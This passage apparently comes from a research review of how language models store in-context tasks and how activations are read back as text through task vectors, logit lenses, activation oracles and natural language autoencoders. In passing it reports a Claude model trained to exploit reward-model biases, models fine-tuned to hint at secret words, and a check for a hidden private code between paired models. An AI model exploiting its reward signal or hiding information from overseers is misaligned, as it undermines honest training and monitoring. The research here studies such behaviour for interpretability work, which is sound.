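| English to French | 84% | 70% | 35% | 54% |
| Present tense to gerund | 95% | 97% | 41% | 80% |
| Present to past tense | 91% | 96% | 33% | 52% |
| Singular to plural | 78% | 89% | 51% | 76% |

Changing a letter's case is the clearest failure. The model did this perfectly with demonstrations, but with the vector it gave the right letter in a nearly random case. The results for tenses are less clear because ordinary ICL also struggled. The vector worked well for copying letters (98%) and giving antonyms (73%). Dong and colleagues match these exceptions to the cases $y=x$ and $y=-x$, but the second match would require the model to represent antonyms as exact opposites.

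However, the theory also rules out tasks on which the vectors work well. If every prediction is a multiple of one vector, at most two answers can rank first, one when the multiple is positive and the other when it is negative. Changing lower case to upper case and copying capital letters each require 26 answers, so a rank-one map could do neither. Yet the vector scored 91% on changing case and 98% on copying. The language model must therefore be using the vector in a way that the simplified transformer doesn't capture, perhaps by combining it with knowledge of letters from training.

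The low scores could have a simpler explanation. The prompt that supplies the vector also ends in a query. If that query is "D", the state at the arrow may already specify "change to lower case", which is wrong for the half of the new queries that are already in lower case. Accuracy on a mixed task would then be about half the average accuracy in the two separate directions, or 48% for case, 39% for French and 42% for plurals. The observed scores are 55%, 35% and 51%. Comparing accuracy on new queries that need the same direction of change as the original query with accuracy on those that need the opposite would test this explanation.

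Dong and colleagues also found that a vector can be more useful than one real demonstration. On changes of word form, LLaMA 13B reached 85% with a vector and no demonstrations, compared with 56% with one demonstration and no vector. If the vector is a single blended demonstration, it evidently guides the model better than an ordinary one.

One way to supply more information is to insert different vectors at all the arrows in a prompt with real demonstrations. With four demonstrations, accuracy on two-way tasks was 67.2% without vectors, 70.4% with one and 72.5% with several. This small improvement doesn't show that more vectors remove the limit.

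### Training a vector instead of extracting it

An extracted vector can fail even if a better vector would work at the same position. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* tests this by training a vector $\theta$ with gradient descent while leaving the model's weights unchanged. Given a query $x$ and its correct answer $y$, the training minimizes

$$-\log p(y \mid x, \theta)$$

The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B on seven tasks: capitals, capitalized first letters, antonyms and four kinds of text classification. With no demonstrations in the prompt, a trained vector at the last token of layer 16 averaged 83.5% accuracy, compared with slightly under 80% for ordinary ICL with eight demonstrations. The trained vector also worked in places where extracted vectors almost always failed.

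| Where the researchers inserted vectors | Extracted hidden state | Function vector | Trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token, layer 16 | 37.8% | 37.3% | 83.5% |
| Fourth token, layer 16 | 2.2% | 2.7% | 78.4% |
| Last five tokens, layer 16 | 18.0% | 31.9% | 86.4% |
| Last token, every fourth layer | 19.2% | 6.1% | 82.4% |
| Last five tokens, every fourth layer | 18.2% | 0.4% | 51.4% |

In the last three rows, the researchers trained a separate vector for each site. Using more vectors did not always help, perhaps because they overfitted the simpler tasks. Trained vectors also kept some effect in late layers, where extracted vectors usually stop working. This failure is therefore partly a limit of extracted vectors rather than of what one vector can do at that depth.

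The results show that one vector has enough capacity for these tasks, but not that the model forms such a vector during ICL. Training uses the correct answers to find a vector that makes the model produce them, much as fine-tuning finds useful weights. The trained vector can contain information that the model would not have inferred from eight demonstrations.

The trained vectors also depend strongly on the answer words. A vector trained on one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, reached 46% accuracy on a second task with the same labels, "true" and "false", but only 0% to 1.3% on the other tasks. None of the seven tasks requires counting or a sequence of different operations, so the experiment doesn't show whether training would overcome the failures on tasks that do.

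### Replaying the effect of the demonstrations

Xiong and colleagues use their exact split of an attention head's output to build a task operator. If the head's output would be $u'$ without direct access to the demonstrations, its full output is

$$u = wu' + b$$

They measure the scaling factor $w$ and the retrieved part $b$ in prompts with eight demonstrations and average each over 32 queries. In a new prompt without demonstrations, they use these averages to replace each head's output $u'$ with $\bar w u' + \bar b$. Because this operator rescales the head's current output as well as adding to it, its effect depends on the query, whereas an ordinary task vector adds or inserts the same information for every query.

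The operator covers every layer and many positions. Each fixed part of the prompt has its own values. The words of the query vary between prompts, so they share one set of values, and the tokens of the answer also share one set. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B on six of the eight tasks. GSM8K and MATH500 are sets of mathematics problems, and GPQA-Diamond contains difficult science questions.

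| Task | Query only | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0% | 49% | 37% | 67% | 69% |
| Reversing a sequence | 0% | 9% | 21% | 60% | 67% |
| Removing duplicates | 0% | 9% | 57% | 66% | 77% |
| GSM8K | 59% | 74% | 64% | 79% | 91% |
| MATH500 | 19% | 26% | 22% | 51% | 61% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 21% | 23% | 20% | 33% | 35% |

The operator recovers most of the benefit of the demonstrations, including on tasks where a single vector achieves little. In Llama-3.1-8B, it raised GSM8K accuracy from 38% to 76% but lowered MATH500 accuracy from 27.6% to 25.4%. The demonstrations added only about one point on MATH500. Some of the gain in mathematics may come from learning how to state an answer, since the scoring requires an exact match.

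In Qwen3-4B, Xiong and colleagues also found that the positions where the operator is needed depend on the task. Translation accuracy still reached 67% when they applied the operator only to the fixed parts of the prompt. The same restriction cut accuracy on reversing a sequence from 39% to 8%, mostly because the operator no longer acted on the query's words. For removing duplicates, the answer positions mattered more, and accuracy fell from 17% to 2% when the operator wasn't applied there.

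When they removed either the scaling or the added vectors and refitted the other part, translation and the sequence tasks fell to 0%. Added information can still sometimes carry a task without scaling, since an ordinary task vector reached 44% on translation in the same model. Adding fixed vectors throughout the model may disrupt it in ways that inserting one vector does not.

### Spread over positions, but still separate from the examples

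The results from lists, mixed tasks and JSON are strong evidence that one vector at the last token does not always hold everything the model needs from its demonstrations. They are much weaker evidence against the task being stored apart from its examples, because a model could form an instruction at each comma, or distribute a rule over many heads, without keeping the particular example words it inferred the rule from.

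Some of the interventions suggest that whatever carries the task is at least partly reusable with different contents. Cheng and Zhang averaged each position over ten prompts with different demonstrations, which should shrink the independent details of those demonstrations to about a third of their original size. Replacing all the output positions with these averages could still switch the task. Similarly, the states that Tikhonov and colleagues took from one car's description worked on another's.

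It is less clear whether task operators store the task apart from its examples. Xiong and colleagues average over queries while keeping the same eight demonstrations, so $\bar b$ can retain details of those demonstrations. They also averaged operators from separate batches of eight demonstrations in Llama-3.1-8B, which should dilute such details. Accuracy did not fall as they added batches, and with 64 demonstrations it exceeded that of ordinary ICL on the task of removing duplicates. This suggests that the batches share most of the useful information.

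A more direct test would find the directions along which operators from different batches differ and remove them from each operator. If the model could still reverse sequences, it would not need the details that distinguish one set of demonstrations from another, even though it needs the operator at many positions. If accuracy collapsed, but removing the same number of random directions had little effect, that would be evidence against this task being stored apart from its examples.

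## How activations are turned into text, and what the text recovers

Researchers can also study an activation by turning it into text, which can be anything from a ranked list of single words to paragraphs written by a second language model. If the text from an antonym prompt's activation named the task correctly but got the words in the demonstrations wrong, that would look like the separation between task and examples that function vectors suggest.

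### Reading a task vector as a list of words

The simplest method, the logit lens, treats a vector from the middle of a model as if it were the model's final state. For a vector $v$, it computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(v)\big)$$

where the rows of $W_U$ are the unembedding vectors and norm is the model's usual rescaling step. This gives a probability for every token, and the researcher reads the top of the list.

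Hendel and colleagues' lists for translation came closer to describing the task than their lists for capitals and gerunds, because they included words such as "translate", which never occurred in the prompts. Todd and colleagues got a similar result for antonyms, where the function vector decoded to words such as "counterpart" and "negate". But their English-to-French vector decoded to nonsense, even though it makes GPT-J translate words into French.

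Todd and colleagues also tested whether the words in such a list make a vector work. They built a second vector that favoured the same 100 tokens as the original. In GPT-J, the rebuilt antonym vector produced the right answer 4.8% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the original, and the rebuilt vectors for most other tasks also did badly. The list therefore leaves out most of what the later layers use. This loss comes from reading only the top of the list, because the scores of all GPT-J's roughly 50,000 tokens together would almost determine the vector, which has only 4,096 entries.

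The logit lens also assumes that a direction means the same thing in a middle layer as at the end of the model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, replaces this assumption with a measurement. Its Jacobian lens estimates how a small change to the activation at token $t$ in layer $\ell$ affects the final state at that token and every later token $t'$, averaged over positions in 1,000 texts:

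$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The lens then decodes $J_\ell h_\ell$ instead of $h_\ell$. Because of the averaging, the top words are those the activation tends to make a model produce, now or later, across many contexts rather than only in the current text.

One experiment with this lens comes close to comparing a category with its contents. The model read lists of 80 words separated by commas, and the researchers counted a word as present at a comma if it was among the lens's top 25 tokens in any layer from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model. When the words were unrelated, only about six of the words read so far were present at any comma, and that number did not grow as the model read more of the list. Only one or two were present at any single layer.

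For lists from one category, by contrast, the top tokens included words that had not appeared in the input. After "shark" alone, they included "whale", "fish" and "ocean". Within a few words, they included nearly all 80 members of the category, even those still to come in the list. When a list changed from animals to colours, most of the animals dropped out of the top tokens after one colour.

The lens therefore identifies the category of such a list well but does not reliably show which words were in it, since "whale" appears whether or not the model has read it. Individual words are easier to identify when the list has no common category, though only the most recent ones remain identifiable.

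A model can also use a property that is missing from the list. The researchers gave the model the same passage after asking either for the next word, which had to be an adjective, or for that word's part of speech. The token "adjective" appeared at three positions in the passage when the question was about the part of speech, and at none when it was about the word itself, although the model correctly supplied an adjective. The result for the past tense was similar. Demonstrations never require a model to name their rule, so the word "antonym" could be missing from a readout for the same reason.

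### Asking a second model about an activation

A list of words doesn't show how they are related. If the top tokens are "arrive", "depart" and "opposite", the prompt might be a set of antonym pairs, a question about the word "arrive" or a sentence about two people who disagree about a journey. Free text can distinguish these cases, but producing it requires a model that can take an activation as input.

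Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about the activations of another model. An oracle's prompt contains the layer number, one placeholder token for each activation and a question, such as whether a film review is positive. At layer 1, they add each activation $v_i$ to the oracle's own state $h_i$ at the matching placeholder, after scaling it to the same length:

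$$h'_i = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

The oracle then writes its answer as usual. About a million training examples teach it to interpret the added vectors. They come from three kinds of task:

- questions about a system prompt, such as what tone it tells the assistant to adopt
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true
- predicting up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations

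The first two kinds mostly reward identifying general properties of a text, while the third rewards recovering its exact words. In principle, the same oracle could therefore answer both "What relation do these pairs share?" and "Which words were in the examples?"

Karvonen and colleagues mainly tested the oracles on information that was absent from the prompt. In one test, the models had learned to hint at a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined activations.

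The question can suggest an answer. An oracle asked "Are these pairs opposites?" can make a reasonable guess even if it reads little from the activation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could shift their scores by 10%. Their main method doesn't use questions.

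### How a natural language autoencoder works

An autoencoder compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the compressed form is a piece of text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, build one from two copies of the model they want to study:

- The verbalizer takes an activation and writes a description of it. Its prompt asks for four or five short snippets, and the activation replaces the embedding of one special token in that prompt.
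- The reconstructor takes only the description and tries to produce the original activation. It keeps the layers up to the one that the activation came from, and a learned linear map with an offset converts its last state into the rebuilt vector.

If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the description and $R$ the reconstructor, training minimizes the average squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2$$

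The researchers scale every activation to length 1 first. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares this error with the error from always guessing the mean activation $\bar h$:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

For example, if guessing the mean gives an average squared error of 0.5 and the reconstructor gives 0.15, the FVE is $1 - 0.15/0.5 = 0.7$.

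Training has two stages because a plain copy of the model has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a token, so it writes nonsense at first. For the first stage, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut passages off at random points, recorded the activation at the last token of each, and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize the passage. They then trained the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

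The second stage needs no summaries. In the versions for open models, each training step works as follows:

1. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation.
2. The reconstructor turns each description back into a vector.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that gave a smaller error.
4. At the same time, ordinary regression adjusts the reconstructor to get closer to the original activation from the same descriptions.

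A further penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting far from its starting point, which helps keep the descriptions readable. The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. The FVE of an NLA for the open model Gemma-3-27B rose from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half of training on 16 GPUs.

The two models could develop a private code, because this objective doesn't require the text to mean what it appears to mean. To check for one, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, reordered them and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, so the reconstructor seems to depend mainly on the text's ordinary meaning. Cutting a description to two or three sentences lowered the FVE substantially, which shows that the more specific parts of the text also help with reconstruction.

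The first stage probably affects what the descriptions cover. Claude Opus 4.5 was instructed to list the four or five features most useful to a language model for predicting the next words, rather than to record what the passage said. The suggested features were genre, style, syntax and the direction of the argument, with examples from the text where relevant. The verbalizer keeps the style of these summaries, so it tends from the start to describe the kind of text. This could explain why the descriptions contain so many general claims, whether or not those claims are true.

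### Right about the theme, wrong about the details

NLA descriptions often contain confabulations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested which claims can be trusted by running the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on passages similar to its training text. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extracted every claim that could be checked against the passage, judged whether it was true and rated how specific it was. Haiku's judgments were generally reliable, with some mistakes.

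Claims about a passage's theme were true more often than claims about specific details, such as quotations. For example, a description of a passage about Korean historical records could correctly place it in the Joseon dynasty but wrongly state that it mentioned the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a particular set of records. Most false claims were, like this one, still related to the passage.

The researchers then deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false but related claim hurt it more than deleting an unrelated one. The differences were too noisy to show which individual claims were false, but they suggest that a wrong detail can still help the reconstruction, since the name of the wrong source still points the reconstructor toward Korean history.

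Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also described the last ten tokens of a passage separately, and found that claims that recurred across several tokens were more likely to be true. With more training, the FVE rose but the share of false claims stayed roughly constant.

A smaller system built on the same idea, which takes activations from the middle layer of Qwen3-8B, makes similar mistakes. On a word problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob, its descriptions captured the steps of the story much better than the names, objects and quantities. At the word "She", it described a girl called Sarah giving away marbles, and at another point a man with 5, 6 or 10 apples. It correctly described taking apples away from a collection at the number 3, and someone having a number of things, losing some and then gaining some at a later full stop.

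The model could store themes and details in the same way and still produce these results, because partial information about a text almost always gives more accurate general claims than specific ones. Someone who knows only that a text is about the Joseon dynasty will be right about the topic but will usually guess wrong about which of the dynasty's many kings it mentions. The Sarah example is slightly more informative, because the description got the structure right and filled in plausible details instead of just being vague.

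The descriptions do recover some details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, in which a man sees a carrot and has to "grab it". The description of the activations at the end of that line mentioned both the carrot and a rabbit. The word "rabbit" had not yet appeared in the text, but the model went on to end the next line with it. The same description also wrongly attributed some lines to the poem.

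The researchers tested whether the word "rabbit" mattered by replacing it with "mouse" throughout the description and changing related words such as "carrot" and "habit". They passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's activation. When the added vector was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house", though only about half of the attempts worked well. The description had therefore identified a specific word that influenced the model's output.

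This suggests that a detail's relevance to the coming text may matter as much as how specific it is. The rhyme word in the couplet determines how the next line ends, while the exact name of a source may matter much less for the next few words of a history text. Neither experiment separates the two factors. The distinction is important for ICL because a model needs the example words in a prompt with arbitrary pairs but can do without them in an antonym prompt.

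### From ordinary text to few-shot prompts

The equivalent result for an antonym prompt would be a description that correctly mentions opposites but gives "hot:cold" as an example when the prompt contained "arrive:depart". None of these experiments tested a verbalizer on few-shot prompts and scored the task and the examples separately. The expectation that descriptions would recover the task but lose the examples is therefore inferred from results on historical prose, a short story and lists of words.

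That inference could fail because a prompt's theme is not the same as its task. The prompt "cat:cats, dog:dogs, horse:" is about animals, and its task is to form a plural. "cat:chat, dog:chien, horse:" is also about animals, but its task is to translate into French. A verbalizer that identifies themes well might mention animals in both cases and miss the rule. In the word problem about apples, the system did recover the sequence of operations, which is closer to a rule than a topic is. But those operations were part of the story, whereas the model has to infer the rule in a few-shot prompt by comparing examples.

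The text an NLA produces also depends on which layer the activations come from. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the activations for their main evaluations from about two thirds of the way through each Claude model. Todd and colleagues' function vectors had stopped working by roughly that depth, so an NLA applied there might describe the answer to the query instead of the task.

Another of their experiments shows how much a description can depend on the layer. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the reward models that score its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. Descriptions from an NLA just before the model's midpoint often mentioned reward-model bias as a general idea. Those from NLAs two thirds of the way through did not, but they frequently mentioned particular biases. An NLA for studying ICL would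 therefore need to cover the middle layers.

### Searching for prompts that produce the same activation

*InverseScope* (Luo, Zhou and Dong, 2025) presents a method that does work on few-shot prompts. It looks for other inputs that give almost the same activation as the original, rather than describing the activation in words. The activation probably represents what these inputs have in common and omits what varies freely among them.

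Let $\hat z$ be the activation from the original input and $z(x)$ the activation from another input $x$. Luo and colleagues want to draw inputs with probability

$$P(x;\hat z) \propto k\!\left(\frac{d(z(x),\hat z)}{\epsilon}\right)$$

where $d$ is a distance, $\epsilon$ sets how close the activations must be, and $k$ gives more weight to smaller distances. Random prompts would almost never come close enough, so the researchers train a generator. They first teach GPT-2 small to write prompts of the right kind, then freeze it and train extra layers that feed in the activation. They also add noise to the activations during training, because otherwise the generator tends to memorize which prompt belongs to which activation.

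To test for a particular piece of information, they define a function $f$ that extracts it from a prompt, such as the task or the query. The feature consistency rate is how often a generated prompt agrees with the original:

$$\mathrm{FCR}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat x}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P(x;\hat z)}\;\mathbf{1}[f(x)=f(\hat x)]$$

Suppose the original prompt demonstrates English-to-French translation and has the query "lead". If eight of ten generated prompts demonstrate the same task but only one has the same query, the rate is 80% for the task and 10% for the query.

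Luo and colleagues applied this to prompts with three demonstrations each, which translated words from English to French, Italian or Spanish, or the reverse. They examined what each attention layer adds at the last token. In Gemma-2-2B, they could not consistently recover either the task or the query from the first 13 layers. The task became clearly detectable around layer 13, and the query appeared strongly only at layer 16. The task also appeared first in LLaMA-2-7B, where it alone was detectable in layers 12 to 14 and the query appeared after layer 15.

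These layers match the range in which task vectors work. Luo and colleagues patched states using Hendel and colleagues' method. The model translated the new query correctly when the state came from layers where the task was detectable but the original query was not. When the state came from later layers, the model answered the original query instead. This supports the suspicion that task vectors fail in late layers partly because the saved state already contains the answer to the original query.

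They propose that the task remains in those later states and that the query only masks it. That is plausible, but they don't test it by removing the query information and checking whether the state becomes usable for new words again. Their consistency rates also measure what each attention layer adds, whereas the patches replace the whole residual stream, including everything earlier layers added.

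The two rates are not directly comparable because the generator only produces prompts from the same six translation tasks. A random prompt would match the original task about 17% of the time and would almost never match its query. If an activation revealed only that the prompt contained English and French words, that would leave two possible tasks, and guessing between them would give a match rate of 50%. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the order in which the task and the query appear than for a representation of the translation rule itself.

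Luo and colleagues scored the generated prompts for the task and the query, but not for the words in the demonstrations. Each generated prompt contains three demonstrations, so the same samples could also be checked for the original words. If those words appeared no more often than in other prompts for the same task, that would be evidence that the attention layers had not passed them to the last token. A higher rate would show that at least some of the examples' content had reached the last token along with the task.

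Another of their experiments shows that the method can detect information that is irrelevant to the model's task. GPT-2 small was given a sentence in which John and Mary are at a store and Mary gives a drink to someone, and it had to supply the name "John". For one attention head in layer 9, the researchers list 11 generated sentences with similar activations. The names and places vary widely, but ten of the 11 mention a drink. The head carried information about the drink to the last token, although what Mary gives away doesn't affect who receives it. Attention heads processing a few-shot prompt might do the same with a word such as "depart".

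## Whether missing example contents are absent from the activation or lost in the description

Suppose an NLA reads the activation at the last colon of "arrive:depart, small:big, common:" and describes a list of opposites, without mentioning any of the four example words. There are at least three possible explanations:

- The activation identifies the task but doesn't contain the words.
- The activation contains the words, but the verbalizer leaves them out.
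- The activation contains some of the words, and the verbalizer recovers them, works out that they are opposites and reports only its conclusion.

Only an activation that lacks the words would show that the model has separated the task from its examples at that position. If the verbalizer worked out the task itself, the activation might not contain the task at all. More than one explanation can also be true, for instance if two of the four words are in the activation and the verbalizer omits them. The evidence for each explanation comes from web text, invented stories and factual questions, so applying it to few-shot prompts requires some extrapolation.

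### Details that the activation lacks

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) examined a publicly released NLA that reads layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B. Dingeto replaced 1,517 specific claims in the NLA's descriptions of web text with false ones, one at a time, and the reconstruction got noticeably worse for only about 2% of them. Paraphrasing a whole description preserved 89% of the reconstruction score, while masking its content words preserved only 4%. The reconstruction therefore depends on the text's broad subject and hardly at all on particular facts.

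Dingeto trained linear probes on the activations to find out whether they contained those facts. After a correction for chance, the probes recovered specific facts about 6% of the time and the general topic about 18% of the time. The figure for facts was the same in layers 16 to 27 and at every earlier position in the text. Dingeto concludes that the missing facts are largely absent from the activation.

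The probes may be too weak to support that conclusion. They recovered the topic only 18% of the time, although the descriptions convey topics well enough to rebuild most of the activation. A good probe should also do better at the earlier positions than at the end of the text, because the earlier positions should include the words that state the facts. The comparison does show that facts are about three times harder to read than topics.

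In another test, Dingeto checked whether the logit lens ranked the true word among its top 50 tokens for each of 316 false claims. It did so for 0.6% of them at the layer the NLA reads and for 10.1% near the end of the model. This suggests that attention heads in the last layers may fetch some facts from earlier positions just before the model needs them.

It is hard to know what an activation from ordinary text should contain, so Dingeto also trained small transformers on stories with a fixed template. Each story gives a name, a place and an object before the point where the activation is recorded, and an activity and an ending after it. Only the name is repeated later in the story. In one story, Mia was in the forest with a compass, but the NLA described her at the market with a mirror, then painting and finally finding a shell.

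The activity and the ending could not have been in the activation, because the model had not reached them yet. The NLA's descriptions included them anyway, and across many stories these details were right no more often than chance. A confident, specific detail can therefore be invented. A probe could fully recover the name, but the place and object had partly faded from the activation. This fits the idea that a model carries forward what it needs for the coming text. By that reasoning, the words in an antonym prompt are more like the place and object, and the examples in a prompt with arbitrary labels are more like the name.

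### Details that the verbalizer drops

The smaller NLA for Qwen3-8B, which described Alice's apples as Sarah's marbles, was compared directly with a linear probe. Its developer gave Qwen3-8B expressions such as "4 * 7 = " and recorded the middle-layer activation at the final space. When the answer had two digits, the probe identified the first digit correctly 100% of the time. The NLA's descriptions contained that digit 52% of the time and never contained the full answer.

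The information was clearly in the activation, but the verbalizer failed to express it. The 52% probably overstates how good the descriptions were, because they mostly mentioned numbers such as 5, 10, 12 and 15 regardless of the answer, and three of those begin with 1. The test concerns a result the model computed rather than a word it read earlier in the prompt, so it doesn't show how often verbalizers omit words from the examples.

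Verbalizers can drop general information too. A probe on the same model's activations identified the language of a text 99.5% of the time, while a language model working from the descriptions scored 50.7% on a yes-or-no version of the question, about chance. The score rose to 78.5% after the developer included multilingual text in the verbalizer's training. If a description of "cat:chat, dog:chien, horse:" didn't mention French, the verbalizer's training might be the reason.

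Dingeto found a similar gap in the template stories. In one set, a probe could read certain details 55–72% of the time, but the descriptions stated them correctly only 15–26% of the time. Dingeto then tested this in a pretrained language model, Pythia-160M, by training it further with an added objective. The objective ensured that a linear probe could tell from an activation whether each of 64 chosen words had occurred in the recent text.

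A new NLA for this model still missed many of the words. When a probe was tuned to find the same share of the words as the verbalizer, about 80% of the words it reported were really there, compared with 44–63% for the verbalizer. A larger reconstructor, a direct reward for true statements and a wider input channel did not close the gap. Dingeto attributes the shortfall to how the verbalizer generates its description, not to what the activation stores. That conclusion applies to a small model with specially trained activations and is the opposite of the one about the released Qwen NLA. Both can be true, because a verbalizer can omit details that are present in one model's activations and invent details that are missing from another's.

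NLA training makes dropped details likely. Suppose each example word adds a component of squared length $s$ to the activation, and the components for different words are perpendicular. Leaving one word out of the description then adds $s$ to the squared error. If $s$ is 0.005 and guessing the mean activation gives a squared error of 0.5, leaving out all four words of the antonym prompt lowers the FVE by only $0.02/0.5 = 0.04$. The NLAs of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues leave 0.2 to 0.4 of the variance unexplained, so missing words could easily account for part of it. A probe could still read every word from the activation if little else varied along those directions.

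The same model shows why a verbalizer might name the wrong words instead of none. Suppose it names a word that is right with probability $p$. The best the reconstructor can do is add $p$ times that word's component, which gives an expected error of

$$p(1-p)^2 s + (1-p)(1+p^2)s = (1-p^2)s$$

This is always less than $s$, the error from naming no word. With $p = 0.2$, naming a word lowers the expected error by 4%, although four out of five named words are wrong. Training therefore slightly favours an uncertain guess over naming no word, as long as the description has room for it.

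*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested how well a reconstructor can tell such details apart. Using one released NLA, it compared each description with rival descriptions by how well they matched the real activation. The NLA's own description won all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations. Against versions of itself with a single claim changed to something false, it won only 60.2% of the time (standard error 6.7 points), which is barely distinguishable from chance.

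The experiment relies on the NLA's original description being true. Since these descriptions often contain false claims, some comparisons may have been between two false claims, which would push the result toward 50%. The experiment also can't show whether the activation lacked the detail or the reconstructor didn't use it. It does show that a description can identify its own activation among many others even if its details are unreliable.

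If verbalizers drop details, better training should recover more of them from the same activations. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, trained a model to rebuild a text of up to 64 tokens from the activation at its last token. A separate model then answered two questions using only the rebuilt text, one about the gist of the original and one about a detail. Further rounds of training taught the first model to favor reconstructions that led to correct answers and kept the original's names and numbers. The table gives scores from 0 to 1 for activations from Llama-3.1-8B.

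| Method | Gist | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 0.380 | 0.465 |
| Best earlier method | 0.454 | 0.531 |
| Rebuilt text, before preference training | 0.415 | 0.500 |
| Rebuilt text, after four rounds | 0.593 | 0.624 |

The best earlier method and both versions of the new one read the same layer, so the improvement suggests that the earlier method missed details the activations contained. Some of the gain may come from lucky guesses, which are more likely in longer texts. The rebuilt texts grew from 27 to 49 words on average, and 28% of them became highly repetitive. Zhao and colleagues limited such guessing by penalizing names and numbers that were not in the original. They also report that their method invented patient names far less often than other verbalizers on clinical summaries, a kind of text not used in its training.

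Almost every method they tested scored higher on details than on gist, the opposite of the pattern in NLA descriptions. The two kinds of question may differ in difficulty, and the texts were much shorter than those Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used. But few-shot prompts are often short too, so the tendency to get themes right and details wrong may be weaker for an antonym prompt than for a long passage about Korean history.

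### Tasks that the verbalizer works out for itself

A verbalizer is a language model, so it can draw conclusions from whatever it recovers. If it recovered only "small" and "big", it could mention opposites without finding any representation of the antonym task. Researchers call this problem text inversion, in which the verbalizer reconstructs part of the input and then answers from that text. A similar doubt applies to task vectors, which might work by giving the model a compressed copy of its demonstrations.

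*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2026) tested whether verbalizers reveal anything that the input text does not. It used two methods older than NLAs. Patchscopes inserts one activation into an ordinary model, which then completes a prompt. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a model to answer questions about all the activations in a layer. The questions were about facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. The baseline was the same model, given the original text and the question but no activations.

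| Information available | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One activation (Patchscopes) | 38% | 27% |
| All activations in a layer (LIT) | 64% | 61% |
| Text only | 64% | 68% |

On average, access to the activations gave no advantage, although with Llama, LIT beat the baseline on both kinds of question about athletes. High scores on these questions are therefore not evidence that a verbalizer has recovered information beyond what is in the input.

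The researchers next trained an inversion model to rebuild the input from layer-15 activations in Llama, and answered the questions from the rebuilt text. With all the activations, this averaged 64% accuracy, compared with 61% for LIT at the same layer. Recovering the text is therefore enough to explain LIT's performance, but the experiment doesn't show that LIT works this way.

In a stricter test, Li and colleagues invented people with a country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and trained a target model on their biographies. The verbalizer was not trained on these people, so it could get information about them only from the target's activations. When the attributes fitted stereotypes about the names, LIT gave the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, its accuracy fell to 3%. When both names and attributes were made up,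 LIT and Patchscopes scored zero on all six attributes. With activations from the model trained on shuffled biographies, the verbalizers' answers matched the stereotypes better than the shuffled attributes the model had learned.

The verbalizers were evidently relying on their own associations, but it is less clear that they missed facts present in the activations. In a related version with at most ten possible values for each attribute, a linear probe scored only 18–38%, so the activations may have carried little of this information in readable form. The reverse experiment casts more doubt on the verbalizers' descriptions. The researchers trained only the verbalizer on the invented people and gave it activations from a model without that training. LIT still produced the "right" attributes 12–45% of the time. Lucky guesses could explain the lowest scores but probably not the highest.

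These experiments did not include NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that NLA descriptions sometimes quote the input, but point out that a description of under 500 tokens can't reproduce the longer contexts they trained on. This limit does little to stop a description from reproducing a few-shot prompt, which may be only ten tokens long. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also speculate that an NLA has less opportunity to make its own inferences, because it receives a single activation rather than the whole text.

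The best evidence that NLAs can recover information absent from the text comes from Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. They made three copies of each of four open models and fine-tuned each copy to hint at a different secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. They gave all three copies the same prompts, which contained none of these words, and applied the original model's NLA without further training. The descriptions named the copy's own secret word at 12–25% of positions in the prompts, and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. Since the prompts were identical, the difference must have come from the activations.

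A test of activation oracles on Qwen3-32B had the opposite result. The researchers gave the model problems that either included all the necessary information or left some out. They selected 54 short segments of its reasoning, such as "No, because it's a", that could occur in either case. Given the activations at these segments, the oracle gave the same answer for both kinds of problem in 53 cases, and it never detected the missing information. Those activations may have contained little information about the problem, whereas the fine-tuning in the other experiment made a single word relevant to everything the model wrote. Verbalizers can therefore extract information from activations that isn't in the text, but a correct description doesn't show that they did.

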